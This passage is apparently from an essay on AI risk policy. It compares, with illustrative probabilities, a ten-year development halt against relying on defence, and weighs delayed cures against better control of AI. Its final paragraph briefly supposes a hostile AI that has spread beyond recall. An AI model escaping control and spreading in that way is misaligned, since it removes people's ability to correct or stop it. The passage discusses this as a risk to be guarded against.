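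The precautionary argument is a convincing reason to demand more from a protective AI than a probable victory. But it doesn't show that the alternatives are safer, and the same strict standard applies to them. Bengio accepts that a rational decision must weigh the advantages and disadvantages of every choice. People therefore need to compare whole policies by the total chance of irreversible loss each one leaves over all the years it affects.

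Suppose that relying on defence alone carries a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe, and that this risk halves every decade. The chance of lasting survival is then 82 per cent. The alternative is to halt AI development for ten years first, with a 0.3 per cent risk each year that somebody secretly breaks the halt and causes a catastrophe. These numbers are only illustrations.

If researchers use the ten-year halt to halve every later risk, the chance of lasting survival rises to about 88 per cent. If the later risks are unchanged, it falls to about 79 per cent, slightly worse than with no halt. To break even, the halt must reduce the later risks by about 15 per cent. People who agree about how bad extinction would be can therefore still disagree about a halt, because they expect it to reduce the later risks by different amounts.

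The comparison should also include the other harms of delay, such as later cures for diseases. Bengio thinks it could be worth finding a cure for cancer somewhat later in exchange for a better chance of keeping AI under control. Deaths in the meantime would also be irreversible, though a far smaller loss than everyone dying. Governments can end a halt that isn't working, but nobody can recall a hostile AI that has already spread. When the probabilities are this uncertain, that is some reason to favour a policy that keeps other choices open.
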